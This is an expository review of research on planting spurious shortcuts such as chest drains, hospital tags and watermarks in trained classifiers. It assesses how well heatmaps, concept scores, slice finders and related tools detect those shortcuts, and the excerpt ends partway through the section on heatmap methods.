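# How reliably tools find planted shortcuts in trained models

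## What shortcuts are and how tools look for them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a model's training data but has no valid connection to the task. Researchers also use the terms spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the faces of the people around it. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well while the cue is present and then fail when it is gone. Several kinds of tools are meant to expose this reliance. Researchers test a tool by planting a shortcut in a model and checking whether the tool finds it.

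Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a well-documented natural case. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is plainly visible on an X-ray. Many of the X-rays that hospitals file under "pneumothorax" show patients whom doctors have already treated. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an image network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were very often those without a drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and measured the model's AUC on each group. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, and random guessing gives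 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The model was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

The effect can be worse than that. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays from a single hospital. One, trained on public data, reached an AUC of 0.856 when the patients with collapsed lungs had tubes and the comparison patients had none. When only the comparison patients had tubes, it could no longer tell the two groups apart. The second pairing is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the algorithm depended on the tubes.

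Newer models still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five scored better on pneumothorax with drains than without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of the six and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Part of the difference may come from how they made the comparison. They also split the patients without pneumothorax by drain, and a drain does little to help a classifier separate two groups that both have one. Their drain labels were also unreliable, as three of five images they inspected by eye showed a drain that the automatic label had missed.

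### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then share whatever correlations the data contain. In the ChestX-ray14 test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so a program that flagged every X-ray with a drain would have caught 80% of the cases without using any information about the lungs.

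In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, as a toy example of the problem. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task using at least three rules, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work well on new pictures made in the same way, so accuracy on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned, however many are tested. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location.

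Testing on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label can expose a shortcut, but somebody has to know which cue to change. Randomising the size of the stars and moons would have ruled out pixel counting but not the location rule. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, and performance drops only after deployment.

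The data alone also cannot determine which cues are illegitimate. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where people designate some of the features as relevant. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is. This becomes a problem when a model bases its decisions on such a feature. The same drain would be the right cue for a model meant to list treated patients. So a tool can at best report what a model depends on, and a person who understands the task has to decide whether the dependence is a fault.

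### The cue, the failing inputs and the description

"Finding the shortcut" can mean identifying the cue (here, the drain), picking out the inputs on which the model fails, or producing a description in words that a person can act on, such as "collapsed lungs without a chest drain". A hospital given that description can collect more untreated cases or avoid using the model on them.

A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, and a failure slice is one on which the model does markedly worse. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two failure slices that the drain shortcut produces: collapsed lungs without drains, which the model tends to miss, and normal X-rays with drains, which it tends to flag.

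A tool can deliver one of the three without the others. If it highlights the drain in a treated patient's X-ray, the user learns the cue but not how often the model goes wrong, or on whom. A tool can also find a group on which the model often goes wrong without identifying the cue. Oakden-Rayner's team ran a simple clustering algorithm on the model's internal representations of the pneumothorax images and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. But the algorithm only sorts the X-rays into groups, so the user still has to notice that the high-error images mostly lack drains, and people are not good at noticing absences. The same procedure separated little of interest on a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays.

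Even a good description of a shortcut starts as a guess. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic method to group chest X-rays by how well a model performed on them. For pneumothorax, the groups differed in how common drains were, but also in which other diseases the patients had, so drains were only one possible explanation. To test it, the researchers used a known performance gap between male and female patients. The gap was significant in ordinary test data, but not after they equalised the share of patients with drains between the sexes. For atelectasis, another lung condition, they looked through the best and worst groups themselves, suspected ECG cables, and hand-labelled 100 images from each group to check. Among patients without the disease, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group's labelled images and 10% of the best group's.

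### Six families of tools

**Heatmaps**, or feature attributions, are the most familiar kind of tool. The user supplies a trained model, one input and the class of interest, and gets a score for how much each pixel or word contributed to the prediction. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output *f(x)* backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed, until every pixel *i* has a share *Rᵢ*. The shares add up to the output, so *f(x) = Σ Rᵢ*. Colouring the pixels by score gives a picture, and the user must judge whether the bright regions make sense. Each heatmap covers only one prediction. As Delzer and Bender note, a shortcut model's heatmaps can look valid for some inputs because those inputs do not contain the cue.

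**Concept scores** measure how sensitive a model's prediction is to a concept the user has defined. To test for drains, the user collects examples with and without drains. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets inside one of the network's layers, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, represents "drain". The score is the slope of the class output along that direction, ∇*f* · *v*. If moving a little way towards "drain" raises the pneumothorax output, the prediction is sensitive to drains. The result is a number for a named concept, which is easier to act on than a coloured picture, but the user has to think of the concept first.

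A **training-example ranking** orders the training examples by their estimated influence on the model's prediction, or on its error, for one test input. If the top-ranked examples for an X-ray with a drain nearly all have drains too, the user has reason to suspect that the model relies on drains. Whether the user finds the shortcut depends on which test input they pick and whether they notice what the top-ranked examples have in common.

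**Slice finders** use a trained model's errors on a labelled dataset to find groups of inputs that may be failure slices. Most convert each input into a list of numbers (often the model's own internal representation), compress those numbers, cluster the inputs, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. The user doesn't have to name a cue but must supply data in which the failures occur. If a test set has no untreated patients, for example, a slice finder can't find the model's errors on them. Domino, a slice finder built by Eyuboglu and colleagues, also describes each group, using a representation that places images and text in the same space.

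**Clustering of heatmaps** applies the grouping idea to explanations. The best-known method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap for every image in a large set, links similar heatmaps in a graph, and looks for clusters. Each cluster is supposed to correspond to one way the model reaches its decisions. In Delzer and Bender's example, half of the handwritten zeros in the data are coloured red, and the heatmaps fall into two clusters, one for zeros the model recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape. Unlike a slice finder, the method doesn't need errors, so it could in principle pick up a shortcut that still gives the right answer every time. Someone still has to look at the clusters and identify each one.

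The last family produces **synthesised inputs**. A counterfactual generator takes a real image and searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. If adding a tube to a normal X-ray changes the model's label to "pneumothorax", the tube matters to that decision. Other methods build an image from scratch to maximise the score for a class, which exaggerates the features the model responds to. The user needs access to the model, usually a separate image generator for the counterfactuals, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise what has changed.

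### Confirming a suspicion and discovering something new

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on drains can make good use of nearly all these tools. They can compute heatmaps for X-rays with drains, define "drain" as a concept, and check whether the top-ranked training examples contain drains. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same advice. It recommends confirming reliance on a visible cue by computing heatmaps on inputs that contain the cue, and for the aligned class, which is the class the cue points to. The user has to know the cue to choose both the inputs and the class.

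Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. If the images she happens to inspect have no tag, the heatmaps can't highlight it, and if "hospital tag" is not on her list of concepts, it gets no score. Success on a known-cue test, where the user is told what to look for, is weak evidence of success on an unknown-cue test, where the user is not told. Most people who audit a model before deployment are in the engineer's position. Oakden-Rayner's team also considered having experts list and label every important subgroup in advance, but observed that such a list protects only against the failures its writers think of.

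Discovery is also much harder to score. The natural measure is the miss rate, the share of a model's shortcuts that the tool fails to find. Nobody knows how many shortcuts an ordinary trained model has. Researchers can check each shortcut a tool reports, but when it reports none, they can't tell whether it missed one or the model has none.

Known natural shortcuts such as the drain are of some use for testing tools, and the slice finder of Olesen and colleagues did recover that one. But they are a biased sample. The drain is on record because a radiologist could see it, so a tool that rediscovers it has only been tested on a shortcut that people can find without the tool. A correlation in the data also does not prove that a particular model relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore argues that assessing a detection method requires a dataset with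 detailed information about its shortcuts, not just one that contains them.

A planted shortcut supplies that information. The experimenters choose a cue, put it into the training data, and verify that the finished model depends on it. If the tool's output omits the cue, the tool has missed it, and repeating the test over many models and cues gives a miss rate for shortcuts of that kind. Running the tool on comparison models that do not rely on the cue gives the false alarm rate. The cue need not be artificial. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) selected real X-rays so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases in the training data had a chest drain, which fixed the strength of the correlation in advance.

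## How a shortcut is planted and a find is scored

Experimenters who plant a shortcut make choices at every step, from picking the cue to scoring the tool's output, and these choices determine what the final number means. Two experimenters can both report that a tool found a planted shortcut but count very different things as a find.

### Choosing a cue

The cue must be something the tool's output can show. A heatmap scores pixels, so the cue must cover a known region of the image for experimenters to know what a correct heatmap would look like. Adebayo and colleagues used three such cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but not the blur.

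Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied the same reasoning to text. The tools they tested score each token (a word or piece of a word), so they planted tokens rather than subtler patterns such as grammar. In the simplest case, the presence of one invented token determines the label. In a harder version, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label, so neither is informative alone. Real classifiers learn cues of this kind. Some largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although a "3" alone would not make a review negative.

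The results therefore apply only to cues that the tool's output can represent. This design can't measure how often heatmaps miss a cue such as the patient's age, because age has no single position in an X-ray.

### Putting the cue into the data

The most direct method is to paste the cue onto one class. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, using 12,282 training images. They pasted the tag onto every image from the pre-puberty stage and no others, so the tag perfectly predicts pre-puberty, which is the aligned class.

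Natural correlations are rarely perfect, and experimenters can make the correlation between a pasted symbol and a label imperfect too. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), each of five labels for chest X-rays has its own symbol. About 81% of the training images have symbols that match their labels, 9% have symbols that contradict them, and 10% have none.

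Experimenters can also create a correlation without editing anything, by choosing which examples to keep. Eyuboglu and colleagues start from a dataset that already records a label *Y* and some other attribute *C*, and pick a target correlation *α* between 0.2 and 0.8. To get a sample of *n* examples with that correlation, the number that have both the label and the attribute must be

*n*(both) = *α*(*n* − 1)*s*_Y *s*_C + *n*_Y *n*_C / *n*

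where *n*_Y and *n*_C are the numbers with the label and with the attribute, and *s*_Y and *s*_C are the standard deviations. Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, half show a chest drain, and *α* is 0.6. Then 400 have both, 400 have neither, 100 show a collapsed lung without a drain and 100 show a drain without a collapsed lung. Looking only for the drain gives the right answer 80% of the time. The planted failure slice is the 200 X-rays on which drain and diagnosis disagree. At an *α* of 0.2 the drain alone gives only 60%, so a model has much less reason to rely on it.

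Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, similarly planted shortcuts in audio classifiers. They chose applause clips that also contained laughter for one classifier, and applause clips without laughter for a comparison classifier. They did the same with four more pairs of sounds, such as birdsong and wind.

Pasting and resampling both create a shortcut, because the model can raise its score by using an illegitimate cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues also built datasets in which one subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class, as night-time photographs might. A model may do badly on these images because it was trained on few of them, not because it used an illegitimate cue, so the rare subclass is a failure slice but not a shortcut.

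The same is true of mislabelling a subgroup. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in SpotCheck, a benchmark for slice finders. ("Blindspot" is the paper's word for a failure slice.) SpotCheck generates simple pictures of coloured shapes, and the model predicts whether each picture contains a square. In one example, every training picture with both a square and a circle has the wrong label. The model learns to misclassify such pictures, and correct labels in the test set expose the errors. The circle has arguably become a cue for "no square", but only because the training labels are wrong. Relying on this cue lowers the model's score on ordinary test data, whereas a shortcut raises it.

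Eyuboglu and colleagues also mislabel examples, but at most 30% of a subgroup. Their benchmark has 1,235 settings with trained models, each made up of a dataset, a model and one or more planted slices. Of these, 706 involve a planted correlation and 529 a rare or mislabelled subclass, so the benchmark's overall score partly measures how well tools find failures unrelated to shortcuts.

Experimenters can also simulate a model instead of training one. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this by drawing each predicted probability at random from a beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. They set the distributions so that the simulated classifier gets 40% of positives and 40% of negatives right inside the planted slice, and 75% of each outside it for photographs or 80% for medical data. The errors outside the slice are random, so there is probably no other coherent failure to find. With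 a trained model, a tool might find a different but real failure, and the experimenters would count it as a miss. But a simulated model has no internal representations, so tools that read them can't run on it. It also has no shortcut, since nothing in it depends on a cue.

### Verifying that the model learned the cue

To check that a model relies on the planted cue, Adebayo and colleagues calculate a spurious score. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the aligned class, add the cue, and count how many switch to that class:

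spurious score = P( *f*(*x* with cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted class and *j* is the aligned class. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. If it classifies 900 of them as pre-puberty once the tag is added, the score is 0.90. The definition excludes images that the model already classifies as pre-puberty without the tag, since the tag can't switch them to that class.

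A shortcut model must score above 0.85 for one of the cues. A clean model must score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, though it could still rely on a fourth cue that nobody checked. The 0.85 threshold admits only models in which the cue overrides almost everything else in the image. Natural shortcuts can be weaker, and a tool that reveals a dominant cue may miss them. For example, the pneumothorax model that Oakden-Rayner's team examined still did much better than chance on patients without drains, so it was using other information as well.

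Other experiments include test images in which the cue conflicts with the label. The chest X-ray study with symbols has one test set with the symbol on all the positive images and another with it on all the negative ones. A model that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first and very badly on the second. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the share of dog photographs with a patch in the training set. As that share rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it.

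Bastings and colleagues build a test set in which only the planted tokens determine the label, and require the shortcut model to score close to 100% on it. The shortcut models all scored at least 99.7%. They also require a comparison model trained on the original data to do no better than chance on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in the texts gives the label away. Those models scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the shortcut models lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy or less on average, so routine testing would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

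*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can be accurate on the planted cue alone without relying only on that cue. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier matched the backgrounds of dog and bird pictures perfectly to the labels. Their model was accurate on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found it accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal could have been right.

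They address this by making the legitimate features useless. They keep each label with probability *r*, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new labels. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, the original picture carries no information about the label, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the cue. They trained 100 models this way on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy, which is very strong evidence that those models use the cue. But the method also removes the competition between valid and invalid cues that exists in real data, so the models are less like the ones that people need to audit.

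The weakest form of verification is a gap in performance. For their trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues require accuracy to be at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. In their experiments on photographs, Plumb and colleagues require a 20-point gap in recall, the share of positive examples that the model identifies. A gap confirms that the model does worse on the slice but doesn't establish why. As Plumb and colleagues acknowledge, the errors might come from a smaller, unlabelled subgroup within the slice.

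Bolaños and colleagues also rely on a gap, which can mislead if one set of clips is easier than the other. They measured recall as an average over the target class and all the others. For the birdsong classifier trained on windy clips, recall fell from 0.889 on clips with wind to 0.713 on clips without. But the comparison classifier, whose training clips contained no wind, also did better on the windy clips (0.845 against 0.762), so nearly half of the drop may be because the windy clips were easier. The evidence of a shortcut is much stronger when the sound of liquids was paired with female speech. The comparison classifier scored 0.829 on both sets, while the classifier trained on the pairing fell from 0.847 on clips with speech to 0.579 on clips without. Pasted cues avoid this problem because the experimenter can test the same image with and without the cue.

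### When planting fails

Some models ignore the planted cue. Bolaños and colleagues trained a classifier on dog sounds that always came with a ticking clock, and its recall was 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without it. They concluded that it had not learned this shortcut and kept the model as a negative control, where the tool should not report clocks.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) offers a general explanation for such cases. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the model can extract and use it). Networks sometimes prefer a more available feature even when it is less predictive. Experimenters can set predictivity exactly but have much less control over availability.

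Mislabelling training images can also fail to plant the intended flaw. Plumb and colleagues tried to plant failure slices in models that detect animals, vehicles or furniture in photographs, by mislabelling all the training images of, for example, zebras or elephants with people. The models learned all the intended slices in only 65 of 90 configurations. They did so in 26 of the 30 configurations with one planted slice, 20 of the 30 with two and 19 of the 30 with three.

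They also compared methods on SpotCheck's simple shapes, using 50 configurations. Mislabelling the whole subgroup worked every time. Flipping each label with 50% probability worked in 36 configurations, and with 30% probability in only 5. Leaving the subgroup out of the training data never worked, because the models still handled the unfamiliar pictures well enough. The most reliable method was rather unnatural. Plumb and colleagues think it unlikely that every image in a real failure slice had the wrong label, and they leave open whether planted slices differ from natural ones.

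Experimenters normally discard cases where the model didn't learn the planted cue, and rightly, since a tool shouldn't report a cue that the model doesn't use. But the remaining cases are not a random sample. When the photograph models had one slice to learn, 54% of the slices they learned were of the more specific kind, such as elephants with people. When they had three, the figure was 40%. Simply comparing models with one and three slices would therefore confuse the number of slices with their specificity, so Plumb and colleagues ran further sets of models that held one of the two constant. A broader bias remains, because every miss rate from such tests covers only cues that models learn readily. If tools also find those cues most easily, the tests overstate how well the tools work.

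### Running the tool and scoring an explanation

Experimenters have to decide how much help to give the tool. For the SpotCheck shapes, Plumb and colleagues gave each slice finder only the test images that contained squares, let it return ten groups, and tuned its main setting on 20 separate configurations with known answers. An auditor has no such answers to tune on, and the choice of setting can make a large difference. The slice finder Spotlight found 88% of the planted slices at two of the four settings they tried and about half at the other two.

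Adebayo and colleagues compare explanations from shortcut models with explanations from clean models, on inputs with and without the cue. This gives four measures, each the similarity between two explanations.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue | Shortcut model, input with the cue | The correct explanation, which highlights only the cue | High |
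| Cause-for-concern | Shortcut model, input without the cue | Clean model, same input | Low |
| False-alarm | Clean model, input with the cue | Shortcut model, same input | Low |
| False-alarm against ground truth | Clean model, input with the cue | The correct explanation for the shortcut model | Low |

The false-alarm measures are included because a method that highlights any conspicuous object would score well on the known-cue measure. It would highlight the hospital tag in a shortcut model, but also in a clean model that ignores the tag.

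The cause-for-concern measure applies when the engineer with the knee arthritis model has only untagged images. A high value means the shortcut model's explanations look like a clean model's, so nothing will alert her. A low value means the explanations differ, but this is harder to interpret because two clean models might also produce different explanations. She would also normally have no clean model for comparison, and even if she noticed something odd, she could not tell from untagged images that a tag was the cause.

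Adebayo and colleagues compare heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical ones. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For concept scores, they use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. If the test finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the distributions are the same.

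They apply the same test to training-example rankings, using the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test input's true class. This measure is awkward because the tagged training examples in a shortcut model all belong to the aligned class, so the shortcut can raise the share and make the model look healthier. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure may give false confidence.

Zhou and colleagues score heatmaps more directly, by the fraction of the total score that falls inside the region *F* where the cue can appear:

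attribution share = Σ_{*i* in *F*} |*sᵢ*| / Σ_{all *i*} |*sᵢ*|

where *sᵢ* is the score of pixel *i*. For models that can only be using the cue, the share should be close to 1. A heatmap with random scores gets a share equal to the region's share of the image, so 0.4 is no achievement if the region covers 40% of the pixels. The region must also include places where the cue is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model can decide by looking only at the top. A heatmap that highlights an empty top edge is then correct, though a scorer who expected it to highlight the bottom watermark would mark it wrong.

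For text, Bastings and colleagues measure precision, the fraction of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of planted tokens. They also report the mean rank, or how far down the list a user must read to find all the planted tokens. If the two planted tokens come first and seventh, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 7.

### Scoring groups of inputs

It is better to score a group that a slice finder returns by comparing it with a slice that the experimenters planted than by measuring the group's error rate. Plumb and colleagues explain why the error rate doesn't work. A random collection of misclassified images has a 100% error rate, but the images have nothing in common. And if a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, a tool that returns only the other 10% would lead the user to think that the model always fails on such images.

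Precision-at-10 is the most common such score. For a planted slice *S* and a returned group *G* whose members the tool has ranked,

precision-at-10 = |top ten of *G* ∩ *S*| / 10

Eyuboglu and colleagues compute this for every group that the tool returns and keep the best value for each planted slice, so useless extra groups don't lower the tool's score. The measure is still standard, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports it for 886 public settings from the same benchmark. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives a reason why the field prefers precision. Tools often split a planted slice into several groups or merge several slices into one, so any measure of coverage depends on how the experimenters match groups to slices.

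Plumb and colleagues measure coverage anyway. They define

precision(*G*, *S*) = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|

and say that *G* belongs to *S* if this is at least a threshold *λ*ₚ. They then pool all the groups that belong to *S* and compute

coverage(*S*) = |(pooled groups) ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

The tool has discovered *S* if the coverage reaches a second threshold, *λ*ᵣ. Two rates summarise a whole run:

discovery rate = planted slices discovered / planted slices

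false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no slice / returned groups

Both thresholds are 0.8 for the synthetic shapes and 0.5 for photographs, where the task is harder.

Suppose a planted slice has 50 images, and a tool returns a group of ten images, nine of which are in the slice. The group's precision is 9/10 = 0.9 and its coverage is 9/50 = 0.18. Under precision-at-10, this is a success if the bar is below 0.9. Under the rules of Plumb and colleagues, the group belongs to the slice but covers too little of it, so the tool has missed the slice, even at the more lenient threshold. If the tool returned four more such groups, each with nine new images from the slice, the pooled coverage would be 45/50 = 0.9 and the slice would count as discovered. A single group of 100 images that contained the whole slice would have a precision of 0.5, which fails the standard for shapes but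 passes the one for photographs.

The better rule depends on what the user needs. Nine similar images out of ten may be enough for someone to recognise the common property. But images can have high precision and still suggest too narrow a description. Plumb and colleagues cite a case in which the planted slice was people wearing glasses and Domino returned men wearing glasses. All the images belonged to the slice, but a user might have concluded that the model performed poorly on men.

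The false discovery rate matters because someone has to spend time inspecting each returned group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *CB-SLICE* that inspecting even a moderate number of groups can be impractical, and that some groups reflect noise rather than a systematic failure. But the rate is much harder to measure than precision. Suppose a tool returns ten groups and five belong to the planted slice. If that slice is the model's only failure, the false discovery rate is 0.5. If three of the other five groups are real failures that arose naturally, it is 0.2. The experimenters need a complete list of the model's failures to tell these two cases apart.

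SpotCheck can provide such a list because its pictures vary in only a few known ways. Plumb and colleagues verified that the models were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, which leaves little room for other failures. Nobody can list every describable subgroup in a collection of photographs, so they report no false discovery rate for photographs. In *HiBug2* (2025), fixing one failure slice also improved the model on overlapping slices, so the number of separate failures in a real model may be ill-defined. The SpotCheck figures leave out every configuration in which the tool discovered nothing.

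## Controlled tests of explanations for image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, concept scores and training-example rankings on the same kinds of models, both with and without shortcuts. They concluded that these explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but are ineffective when the user does not know what to look for. Later experiments suggest that this confirmation is less reliable, mainly because heatmaps often highlight a cue that the model ignores. The conclusion about unknown shortcuts is probably right in practice, but the paper's results are not enough to establish it.

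Besides the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues ran their experiments on knee X-rays (5,778 for training) showing five grades of arthritis, and on photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a much larger standard image classifier. For each condition they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### Known and visible cues

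All four heatmap methods start from the gradient. One uses it directly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network.

The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged images matched one that highlights only the hospital tag, which is the correct explanation for a shortcut model. Each cell gives the similarity for shortcut models, then for clean models.

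| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The shortcut models' heatmaps highlight the tag, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.88. But the clean models' heatmaps also match it, at 0.41 to 0.81, although those models ignore the tag. Averaged over the twelve cells, the similarity is only 0.08 higher for the shortcut models, and for gradient heatmaps of dogs it is higher for the clean models. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore rather weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes.

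Guided backpropagation scores best on shortcut models but also has the worst false alarms. Earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of this type hardly respond to the parameters in a network's upper layers. Such a method can't depend much on what the model has learned, so it may simply be tracing prominent shapes.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested that explanation directly in *Feature salience* (2026). They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the shortcut set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set. Networks trained on the shortcut set reached an AUC of 0.92 on similar data, but 0.79 on data where the watermark did not predict the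 animal. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both kinds of data.

They then computed heatmaps with five methods and compared the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area with the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without the watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with it, regardless of the training set. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the choice between the shortcut and balanced training sets explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced a similar pattern.

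A further test reversed the number code for brightness, so that darker pixels had higher values. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. That is hard to explain if the heatmaps mainly reflect what the network uses.

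Some of the importance given to the watermark was warranted, because it slightly disturbed the predictions even of networks that had never encountered one in training. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the scores, which removed the distinction between evidence for and against "dog". That distinction might have helped to separate the shortcut networks from the others. Their cue was also weaker than a tag that appears on every image of one class. Still, the false alarms in the table are clearly not peculiar to one experiment.

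Clark and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the image, because a method that highlights anything conspicuous will do well when the planted cue is conspicuous.

### Do other heatmap methods do better?

SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, performed best among the heatmap methods in two other experiments. It hides patches of an image in many combinations and divides the resulting changes in the output among the patches. LIME, a related method, also hides patches but fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

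Zhou and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Their bird classifiers could do well only by using a planted cue, which was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Nearly all of a correct heatmap's score should therefore fall inside the region where the cue can appear, but no method consistently came close to 100%. When that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP averaged 69%, compared with the 40% expected from a random heatmap.

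SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the cue. As a network becomes more accurate on such data during training, it must be relying more on the cue, so the cue's share of the heatmap should grow. That share grew consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. The methods also often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. LIME and similar methods work by hiding parts of the image, so they can't easily add a missing watermark.

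In those tests the original picture carried no information about the label. Zhou and colleagues also let it carry some, by keeping each label with a probability *r* between 0.5 and 1. There is no single correct share for the cue in that case, so they worked out a minimum from the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit. If *M* is the cue, *O* the original picture, and *a* the accuracy a model reaches with the features in brackets, the cue's credit is

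*v*(*M*) = ½ [ *a*(*M*) − *a*(nothing) + *a*(*M* and *O*) − *a*(*O*) ]

A nearly perfect model has an accuracy of about 1 when the cue is present, whether or not the picture is too. Guessing gives 0.5, and the picture alone gives at most *r*. The cue's credit is therefore at least ½(1.5 − *r*). The total credit to be divided is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 1.5 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, at least 70% of the heatmap's score should fall on the cue.

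The researchers trained 120 models at six values of *r*. For the watermark, SHAP's share fell as *r* rose, as it should, and the gradient stayed in the permitted range for images that had the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other cues. This result is particularly poor for SHAP, since it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more positive about SHAP in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays in which they had planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and in no negative ones. The test images had the same proportion, so ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut. The AUC rose with the proportion, to almost 1 at 100%.

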